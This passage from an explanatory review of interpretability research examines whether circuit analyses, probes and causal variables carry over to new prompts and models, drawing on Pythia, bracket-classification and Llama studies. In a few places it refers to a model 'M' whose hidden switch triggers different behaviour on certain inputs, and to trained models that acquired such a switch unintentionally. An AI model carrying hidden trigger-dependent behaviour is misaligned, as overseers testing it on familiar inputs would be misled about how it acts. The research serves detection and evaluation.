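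To test whether the same methods would have detected real specialisation, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. If a prompt began with one cue, the model had to copy a word from earlier in the prompt, and if it began with another, the model had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. The cue works much like the switch in M. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads harmed the copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating MLPs did the reverse, so the two rules relied on different parts of the network.

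In those six models, the circuits ACDC found for the same rule shared 79% of their combined connections, while circuits for different rules shared 21%. The circuits' accuracy fell from 99.9% on their own rule to 57.7% on the other, and the extra connections for one rule gave no benefit on the other.

The control shows that the methods can detect specialisation in a tiny network trained to have it, but they could still miss weaker specialisation in the Pythia models. Makou and colleagues estimate that their transfer test could reliably detect only advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

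They also repeated the main comparison on a grammar task, in which the model has to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject when a noun of the opposite number is closer to the verb. This produced another 75 circuits. In the three bands they could match for word length, transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%. The connections common to most conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy, this time in all five models. Only the circuits from Pythia-410M did reliably better on their own band, by 1.9 percentage points. The researchers did not repeat the activation swaps for this task.

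These results don't contradict those of Franco and colleagues. Changing word frequency leaves the copying rule the same, whereas changing the order of the names affects which cues identify the answer. Franco and colleagues also found the differences in which signals pass along a connection, and Makou and colleagues' circuits don't include that information. Together, the studies show that how much two circuits overlap is not enough evidence of whether they use the same mechanism. To decide, researchers have to run each circuit on the other's prompts or swap activations between them.

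### Scoring components or connections

Suppose a circuit includes the connection from head A to head B, but A also sends its output to heads C and D through connections outside the circuit. An *edge-level* test keeps what A sends to B and corrupts what it sends to C and D. A *source-level* test keeps everything A sends. According to Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies use source-level tests.

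The universal core's accuracy ranged from 12% to 62% at the edge level, depending on the model, and from 51% to 99% at the source level. The gap between the two levels was 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and 85 in Pythia-1.4B, so a core can look nearly complete when tested as a set of components even if it mostly fails as a set of connections.

Both scores can be correct, because they support different claims. A good source-level score is evidence that the circuit includes the important components, but not that it includes the important routes between them, since the test leaves other routes open. Researchers who publish a circuit diagram need the edge-level score to justify its arrows.

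The extraction method also matters. Makou and colleagues compared ACDC with EAP-IG, which ranks connections by gradients averaged along a path between two prompts. The two methods' circuits shared 28% to 60% of their combined connections. In the models above 70 million parameters, ACDC circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered at most 15%. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many connections in these models to recover at least half. But EAP-IG circuits also had no consistent advantage on their own frequency bands, which suggests that the lack of specialisation isn't peculiar to ACDC. Franco and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who found that the structure of EAP-IG circuits can vary greatly across models and tasks.

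### How much two circuits have in common

Researchers often compare circuits by their *Jaccard index*, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across the two sets. If two lists of ten heads have eight in common, there are twelve distinct heads in all, and the index is 8/12, or 0.67. Sheng and Fu (2026) show in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that the index can depend almost entirely on how the software handles ties.

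Sheng and Fu trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs, and compared a normal model with one in which training had fixed 75% of the weights at zero. For each model, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the extracted graph. On proofs that both models got right, the two lists had an average Jaccard index of 0.666. But many heads had equal scores, and the software had chosen among them by their order in the network. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random instead, using the same graphs and scores, the index fell to 0.028.

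Sheng and Fu measured overlap in another way. They grouped connections by layer, by the types of component they join and by whether they also appear in circuits for simpler proofs, then compared the ten strongest groups in each model. The average index was 0.163, but random choices weighted by the groups' scores gave 0.155. Even a high index may be only slightly above chance. Repeated extractions from the same sparse model had an index of 0.78 to 0.80, while a random baseline of the same size gave 0.75 to 0.77. An overlap therefore needs a random baseline before we can say whether it is high or low.

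Some proofs in the study combine two simpler rules, and their circuits contain components that don't appear in the circuits for either rule alone. When Sheng and Fu ablated these components in the sparse model, accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the proof, while accuracy on the simpler proofs stayed at 99.5% or above. The extra components therefore help the model combine the rules, and ablating them gave clearer evidence of this than comparing the circuits' shapes did.

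Sheng and Fu recommend that circuit studies report how they extracted each circuit, how they broke ties and what random baseline they used. Makou and colleagues also recommend extracting a circuit several times and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits from the same condition. Yet the circuits worked about as well on each other's test prompts as on their own, so researchers who extracted only one circuit would have had little indication of which connections were stable.

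### From one trained model to another

A claim such as "language models use these heads to copy names" covers other trained models as well as other prompts. Trott points out that such a claim can't identify a head by its number, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. If two copies of the same architecture are trained on the same data from different random starts, there is no reason to expect the third head in a layer to play the same role in both.

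Trott proposes five ways in which mechanisms in two models might correspond. They might perform the same function, appear in similar layers, form at a similar point in training, connect to other components in a similar way, or have weights with a similar geometric structure. A finding may carry over in some of these ways but not others.

Trott tested when and in which layer models form heads that attend to the immediately preceding word, using Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random starts for each size. The heads consistently formed after around 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. Larger models formed them slightly earlier and had stronger ones. The layer was less consistent than the timing. In the 14-million-parameter models, for example, the heads appeared in layer 3 after some random starts and in layer 4 after others.

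So someone who finds such a head in one Pythia model has good reason to expect one in another, but would have to search for it again. This conclusion covers only where the heads attend, because Trott didn't test what they contribute to the models' predictions. The models also had closely related architectures and the same training data, so they were more likely to agree with each other than with a model from another developer.

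Combining results from several models can also create patterns that no single model has. Makou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between circuit size and the share of connections common to all conditions when they pooled their five models, but the average correlation within individual models was 0.01. The pooled correlation reflects differences between the models.

### Average faithfulness and single prompts

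For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues give faithfulness as the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers:

$$100\% \times \frac{D_{\text{circuit}}(x)}{D_{\text{model}}(x)}$$

Here $D$ is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one on prompt $x$. The numerator comes from a run with everything outside the circuit ablated, and the denominator from the full model. Averages of this score can hide serious failures. Suppose the full model's $D$ is 4 on each of two prompts, while the circuit's is 10 on the first and −2 on the second. The circuit's faithfulness is then 250% on the first prompt and −50% on the second, which averages to 100%. Yet the circuit favours the wrong name on one of the two prompts and doesn't match the full model's $D$ on either.

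Errors on different prompts can't cancel out if the measure is never negative. Makou and colleagues, for example, measure faithfulness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the circuit and the model give every possible next word the same probability, and positive otherwise. But the average can still be low when a few prompts have large errors.

Such errors occur in the IOI circuit, the one researchers have studied most. In a 2024 evaluation cited by Makou and colleagues, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for the inputs on which published circuits differ most from the full model. They found that the IOI circuit can fail systematically on certain types of input, including ordinary ones not designed to make it fail.

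Makou and colleagues' own results also show that circuits with similar average accuracy can differ on individual prompts. Two circuits that are each right on 88% of prompts, for example, would agree on only 76% if they failed on entirely different ones. In the four larger Pythia models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts. On the remaining 7% to 22%, one circuit was right and the other wrong, so one of them must have failed to match whether the full model got the prompt right.

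Circuits can also do worse on a new population of prompts when the model itself does not. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two bands of rarer words were right on 92.1% of prompts with more common words, but circuits from the two bands of more common words were right on only 71.7% of prompts with rarer words. The full model was right on at least 92.9% of prompts in every band. Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the connections in the circuits for more common words. On the grammar task, the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

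Counting failures is better than averaging scores for estimating how often a circuit fails. If a circuit and the full model choose the same name on all 300 prompts drawn at random, the calculation from the previous section gives 95% confidence that they disagree on less than 1% of prompts, for that population and that kind of ablation. This doesn't tell us whether the circuit is reliable on a particular new prompt. We could check by running both on it, but then we would already have the model's output and wouldn't need the circuit to predict it.

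## Experiments that predict behaviour on new inputs from a model's internals

The most direct test of whether a finding about a model's internals carries over from familiar inputs to new ones is to use it to predict the model's behaviour on the new inputs, then run the model to check. Faithfulness scores and patching effects measure how a model responds when an experimenter changes its activations. This test instead checks the finding against the outputs of the unmodified model, which are what users see.

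Testing predictions on new inputs can also decide between explanations that fit the same evidence. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation model that might choose a word's gender by using a person's profession as a proxy, or by representing gender directly. Both explanations can be reproducible on the original data. Finding out which one justifies an intervention requires inputs on which they predict different outputs.

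### Predicting which answers are wrong

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a language model's answer to a new prompt is correct. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on five tasks whose mechanisms earlier research had described at least partly:

- supplying the name that isn't repeated in a sentence, the task for which Wang and colleagues found their circuit
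- judging whether a price lies between two others (PriceTag)
- naming the country a city is in (RAVEL)
- answering multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU)
- following an instruction not to reveal any knowledge of Harry Potter (UnlearnHP)

For each task, the researchers started from a simple algorithm with an intermediate variable. In the name task, the variable is whether the right answer is the first or the second name. They ran distributed alignment search on prompts that the model answers correctly, which they call the verified set, to find where the model stores this variable.

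Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, then checks whether the model still computes the variable on a new prompt:

1. Run the model on the new prompt, which might contain Chinese names instead of American ones. Save the part of the activation that holds the position variable, and note the answer. Suppose the model answers with the first name.
2. Take a prompt from the verified set, such as one in which Mary and John are working and Mary gives someone a snack. The right answer is John, the second name.
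3. Run the model on this prompt with the saved values in place of its own. If they clearly represent "first", the model should now answer "Mary".
4. Repeat this with other verified prompts and count how often the model gives the expected answer.

With $k$ verified prompts $x_1, \dots, x_k$, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[M_{V \leftarrow v}(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

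where $v$ is the saved value of the variable, $M_{V \leftarrow v}$ is the model with that value patched in, and $y_i$ is the expected answer. The bracket counts 1 if the two agree and 0 otherwise. A high score is a prediction that the answer to the new prompt is correct. The swaps are interchange interventions, but they test a new prompt rather than the algorithm.

*Value probing* avoids the repeated runs. The researchers train a simple classifier on the verified set to read the variable's value, such as "first" or "second", from the activation. They use the classifier's confidence on a new prompt as the score, which should be low if the activation lies between the two values or far from anything in the verified set.

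Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's confidence, the probability it gives to the words of its answer. They also trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers using the activation at the last word of the prompt. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5.

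The table shows each method's AUC on familiar prompts and then on one kind of new prompt. For confidence, it uses the best of four versions.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Last-word probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 0.80 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| PriceTag: another currency | 96% → 91% | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
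| RAVEL: examples from Suriname | 90% → 72% | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
| MMLU: a distracting option | 65% → 55% | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| UnlearnHP: reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.77 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

The last-word probe did better than counterfactual simulation on three of the five tasks when the prompts were familiar, but worse on all five when they were new. Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten kinds of change that the researchers tried, and across all ten it raised the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. One exception was lengthening the Harry Potter passages, where using the model's confidence gave an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.86 for counterfactual simulation.

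A further test on the city task varied the country used in the prompt's two worked examples. The model's accuracy fell from 89% with Vietnamese cities to 72% with Surinamese ones, and the AUC of its confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.74, while the AUC of counterfactual simulation stayed between 0.92 and 0.95 for all seven countries.

On the exam questions, counterfactual simulation had little or no advantage over the model's confidence. These questions cover subjects from abstract algebra to international law, and the researchers knew only the part of the mechanism that picks one of several options. Knowing this part helps detect when the model loses track of the options, but not when it lacks the knowledge to answer.

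### What the score leaves out

Counterfactual simulation needs the model's activations and answer on the new prompt, so the analyst has to run the model first. She can then estimate whether the answer is likely to be right, which the run alone doesn't show, but she can't use the method to predict the answer itself. Value probing comes closer to prediction because it can stop at the layer where the variable is stored, before the model has produced an answer. But it was less reliable than counterfactual simulation on every new population in the table.

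The method also tests whether the model's answer agrees with the variable, not whether the variable is correct. Suppose the variable strongly but wrongly indicates that the answer is the first name, and the model outputs that name. Patching the variable into verified prompts will then produce the first name each time. If the analyst takes the expected position from the model's answer, the score will be perfect even though the answer is wrong.

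Huang and colleagues write that the expected position can come either from the model's answer or from the new prompt. Taking it from the prompt would catch this mistake, but that requires knowing the right answer, and someone who knows the right answer can compare it with the model's answer directly. The near-perfect result on names is therefore impressive only if the position came from the model's answer.

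An AUC is also a poor guide to how many warnings would be false in practice, because the test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Suppose a model is right 96% of the time, and an analyst sets a threshold that flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, she would flag 32 of the 40 wrong ones and 192 of the 960 right ones, so only one in seven flagged answers would be wrong.

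Measuring accuracy on Chinese names by ordinary testing requires the right answers for a sample of those prompts. Counterfactual simulation requires right answers only for the familiar prompts, but it takes $k$ extra runs of the model for each new prompt. An analyst could instead use those runs to ask the new question in $k$ different wordings and count how often the answers agree. Huang and colleagues didn't compare the two methods, so their results show that causal variables predict better than confidence scores and ordinary probes, but not that they predict better than extra runs of the model.

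### Two rules that agree on the training data

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, made predictions without using the new inputs at all. They trained 270 small transformers, with one to three layers, to classify strings of brackets as true or false. There were two rules that the models could learn:

- Equal count: a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
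- Nesting: a string is true if, in addition, every closing bracket comes after the opening bracket that it closes.

Both rules gave the same answer on every training string. For example, `(()())` is true under both, and `())))(` is false under both. The new strings, such as `())(()`, had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but weren't properly nested. A model would label them true if it followed the counting rule and false if it followed the nesting rule.

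All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but they differed on new ones. About a quarter classified every new string as true, while others classified at least 90% of them as false. Eighteen one-layer models instead classified a new string as true whenever it began with an opening bracket. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it misclassifies half of the false ones. So these models contained something like the switch in the model M, which turned on a different behaviour for new inputs, although nobody had put it there deliberately.

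The researchers then looked for signs of the nesting rule in attention patterns on familiar strings. A position violates the rule if the string has more closing brackets than opening ones up to and including that position. In `())(()`, this happens only at the third bracket. One violation is enough to make a string badly nested. Li and colleagues call an attention head *hierarchical* if its attention at the end of the string separates violations from other positions in at least 80% of the strings that contain both.

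Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head labelled most of the new strings false, as the nesting rule requires. But only 68% of all the models that did so had such a head, so checking for one misses the other 32%. No one-layer model had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule.

The researchers repeatedly split the 270 models into 150 for fitting and 120 for testing. They also tried holding out all the models with a particular depth and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The table gives the AUC for predicting which held-out models follow the nesting rule.

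| Evidence about the model | Random split | Training settings not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Has a hierarchical head on familiar strings | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention on familiar strings | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If similar models are available, knowing how a model was trained is a better guide to its behaviour on new inputs than looking inside it. When the training settings are new, they are almost useless for prediction, but the attention patterns still carry some information.

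Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. In the training sentences, the first auxiliary was always the main verb's, so a model could produce the right questions by moving either the first auxiliary or the main verb's auxiliary. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main verb's auxiliary produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

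The sign was an attention head that attends to the main auxiliary just before the question begins. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% moved the main auxiliary on new sentences. The paper's figures imply that about 40% of the other 20 models did too, and about two-thirds of all 79. As a predictor of this behaviour, the head had an AUC of 0.76. It is useful evidence of how a model will treat new sentences, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty.

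These fully qualify as predictions about new inputs, because they use only what happened on familiar ones. But running the models on new inputs would be far easier. Testing a bracket model on a few badly nested strings would usually show which rule it follows, and Li and colleagues ran each model on 1,000 such strings to find out. Anyone who knows the two rules well enough to look for hierarchical heads can also write a string on which the rules differ.

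The approach could be worthwhile if the relevant inputs were unavailable or dangerous to run. It would also need many comparable models, because the evidence linking hierarchical heads to nesting comes from comparing across models. A developer with one large language model would not have them. Li and colleagues present their result as a proof of concept and warn that single heads may matter less in larger models.

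### Removing a pattern can strengthen the rule it predicts

The obvious explanation for the bracket result is that hierarchical heads detect violations and the rest of the model uses their output to reject the string. To test this, the researchers made every head attend equally to all earlier positions and measured how the models' answers changed.

Most of the hierarchical heads were one of two types. *Violation-detecting heads* always attend more to violations. *Sign-matching heads* attend to violations if the string ends at one, and otherwise to the remaining positions. Every new string ends with equal counts, which is not a violation, so a sign-matching head attends to everything except the violations.

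Flattening the attention made models with violation-detecting heads follow the nesting rule less closely, as expected, but it made models with sign-matching heads follow the rule more closely. The sign-matching heads indicated that a model had learned nesting, yet they interfered with its use of the rule. The same pattern appeared when the researchers changed one head at a time and when they used average attention instead of even attention.

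The reversal depends on classifying heads by what they do on the new strings. When Li and colleagues classified them by what they do on familiar strings, ablation tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. One reason is that 25% of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings attended to violations on new ones. An analyst who had seen only familiar strings would not have known which heads were suppressing the rule.

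The results of ablation on familiar strings would not have helped much either. Flattening all attention reduced accuracy on those strings by only 0.6% on average, although it had large effects on new strings. Across models, the effects on familiar and new strings had a correlation of just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that models have backup circuits that make up for the loss on familiar inputs but become unreliable on others. If so, an ablation that does no harm, even on thousands of familiar inputs, is weak evidence that the ablated component is unimportant.

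In the models that form questions, ablating the heads that attend to the main auxiliary changed performance on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average. The bracket models therefore show that a pattern can work against the rule it predicts, but they do not show that this is common.

### Steering vectors on other prompts

Ablation effects were only weakly correlated between two kinds of bracket string, so there is also no reason to assume that a steering vector will have the same effect on every kind of prompt. Researchers make such a vector from one collection of prompts, often by comparing activations on contrasting examples.

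Li and colleagues cite three studies of language models from 2024 and 2025 as showing that features with a causal effect on one distribution of data may have none on another. One of these, Kissane and colleagues' case study of the direction associated with refusal, found that the features a sparse autoencoder learns depend heavily on its training data. Success on the original prompts therefore can't be assumed to hold for the model in general. This evidence doesn't establish how often steering vectors fail, which will depend on the behaviour and on how different the new prompts are.

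An analyst can easily measure such a rate for a particular vector. She can apply the vector to new prompts drawn at random from the population where she plans to use it, and bound its failure rate as she would in an interchange experiment. Running the unmodified model can't replace this test, because it doesn't show what the vector does.

### Whether a predictor has to be causal

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour, while Li and colleagues conclude that features it doesn't use to produce them can also predict behaviour. The two groups predicted different things, so their conclusions don't necessarily conflict.

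Huang and colleagues try to identify which of a single model's answers are wrong. A useful signal has to vary across prompts with whatever makes the model succeed or fail. A variable on the path from prompt to answer is likely to do this. A probe elsewhere in the network may have learned a pattern that happened to accompany errors on the familiar prompts, and that correlation can break when the prompts change.

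The study tests this explanation fairly cleanly. On Chinese names, a probe at the last word of the prompt had an AUC of 0.61, while the same kind of probe on the position variable reached 0.81. Both were trained the same way, so the gain came from knowing where to probe. On the reworded Harry Potter prompts, though, both probes had an AUC of 0.65.

Li and colleagues compare many models to find out which rule each has learned. A by-product of learning the rule is enough to identify it. They draw an analogy with genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to a different response to painkillers. A doctor could use hair colour to predict a patient's response, even though changing the hair colour would not change the response.

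Such a correlation is reliable only while its cause stays the same. Depth and weight decay were excellent predictors among models trained with familiar settings, but their accuracy fell almost to chance among models trained with new ones. Attention patterns also lost accuracy, though less. It is therefore risky to assume that a correlation found in one population will hold in another, whether the populations consist of prompts, as in Huang and colleagues' study, or models, as in Li and colleagues'.

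A causal effect doesn't make a feature a good predictor either. Huang and colleagues found that features which passed more interchange tests generally predicted correctness better, but this relationship disappeared among features with near-perfect interchange accuracy. Some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not it makes a mistake later. In the name task, for example, a model could represent both names correctly and still choose the wrong one.

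Li and colleagues' ablations also can't prove that the heads in the question-forming models play no causal role, since a backup may have taken over when they were removed. But the ablations do show that the predictions could be made without a settled causal account. Such an account matters more to an analyst who wants to change the model. If she tried to weaken the nesting rule by disabling the sign-matching heads that accompany it, she could make the model follow the rule more closely.

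### Building an input that should fail

A finding about a mechanism can also suggest an input that should make the model fail. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) did this in *When models manipulate manifolds*, a study of how a language model performs a counting task. According to Li and colleagues, Gurnee's team inspected the model's attention patterns, proposed a specific way the mechanism could fail, and constructed a "visual illusion" to test their causal account.

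This is a demanding test, because an explanation that only fitted the original texts would be unlikely to identify an unusual input that causes a specific error. It also uses interpretability to find rare failures. Random testing is bad at finding these, but someone who understands the mechanism may be able to write a text that causes such a failure on the first attempt.

One successful illusion refutes the claim that the model counts correctly on every text. It doesn't show how often ordinary texts cause the error, or whether the mechanism has other weaknesses. To find the rate, researchers would still have to run the model on a random sample of ordinary texts.

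*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* proposes regularly using a model's internals to help choose test inputs. Existing evaluations miss failures that their designers never considered, and the internals might point to harder tests tailored to that model. The evidence would still come from running the model on those tests.

### A competition on mathematical problems

The largest planned comparison of methods is a competition announced for 2026 and described in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026). It tests whether interpretability can predict the reliability of models that solve olympiad-level mathematics. Each entry receives a problem, a model that solves it correctly, and a type of change, such as new wording, renamed variables or added irrelevant information. The entry must predict whether the model would still solve the problem after changes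 of that type.

Mathematicians have written a step-by-step solution to each problem as a short program, so the organisers can alter the problem and compute the new answer automatically. The organisers run each model on many altered versions of a problem and label it not robust if it fails on most of them. They plan to use 180 problems and at least eight models, which gives about 1,200 cases for training and 240 for the final test.

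Their preliminary runs show that even strong models can be sensitive to such changes. On one problem, GPT-5.2 was right every time with the original wording and 60% of the time after rephrasing. On another, typing errors lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 60% to 30%. These are selected examples, so we can't tell from them how common such drops are.

The organisers plan to publish the final results on 1 December 2026. So far, the only scores are for two baselines, which they tested on a model with eight billion parameters. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A probe on the activation at the last word of the problem was right 58.4% of the time (±7.5 percentage points), and a classifier that uses signs of the model's uncertainty while it reasons was right 69.2% of the time (±10.1). Neither baseline identifies a mechanism, so the scores aren't evidence for or against the kind of causal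 analysis that Huang and colleagues did.

The final ranking may not settle that question either. The rules let entrants use any statistics about a model's outputs, as well as its weights and activations, so a high score would not by itself show that looking inside the model helped. Štefánik and colleagues also leave out cases where the model's behaviour isn't clearly robust or clearly fragile, which makes the task easier than judging every problem. Because the 240 test cases involve only 30 problems, small differences between entries could be due to chance.

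The competition's labels come from ordinary testing. Where someone has written a program that generates altered problems and their answers, running the model on those problems is the better way to find out whether it is robust. A method that did well in the competition could be useful for problems without such programs, but only after researchers had checked that it stays accurate on those problems.
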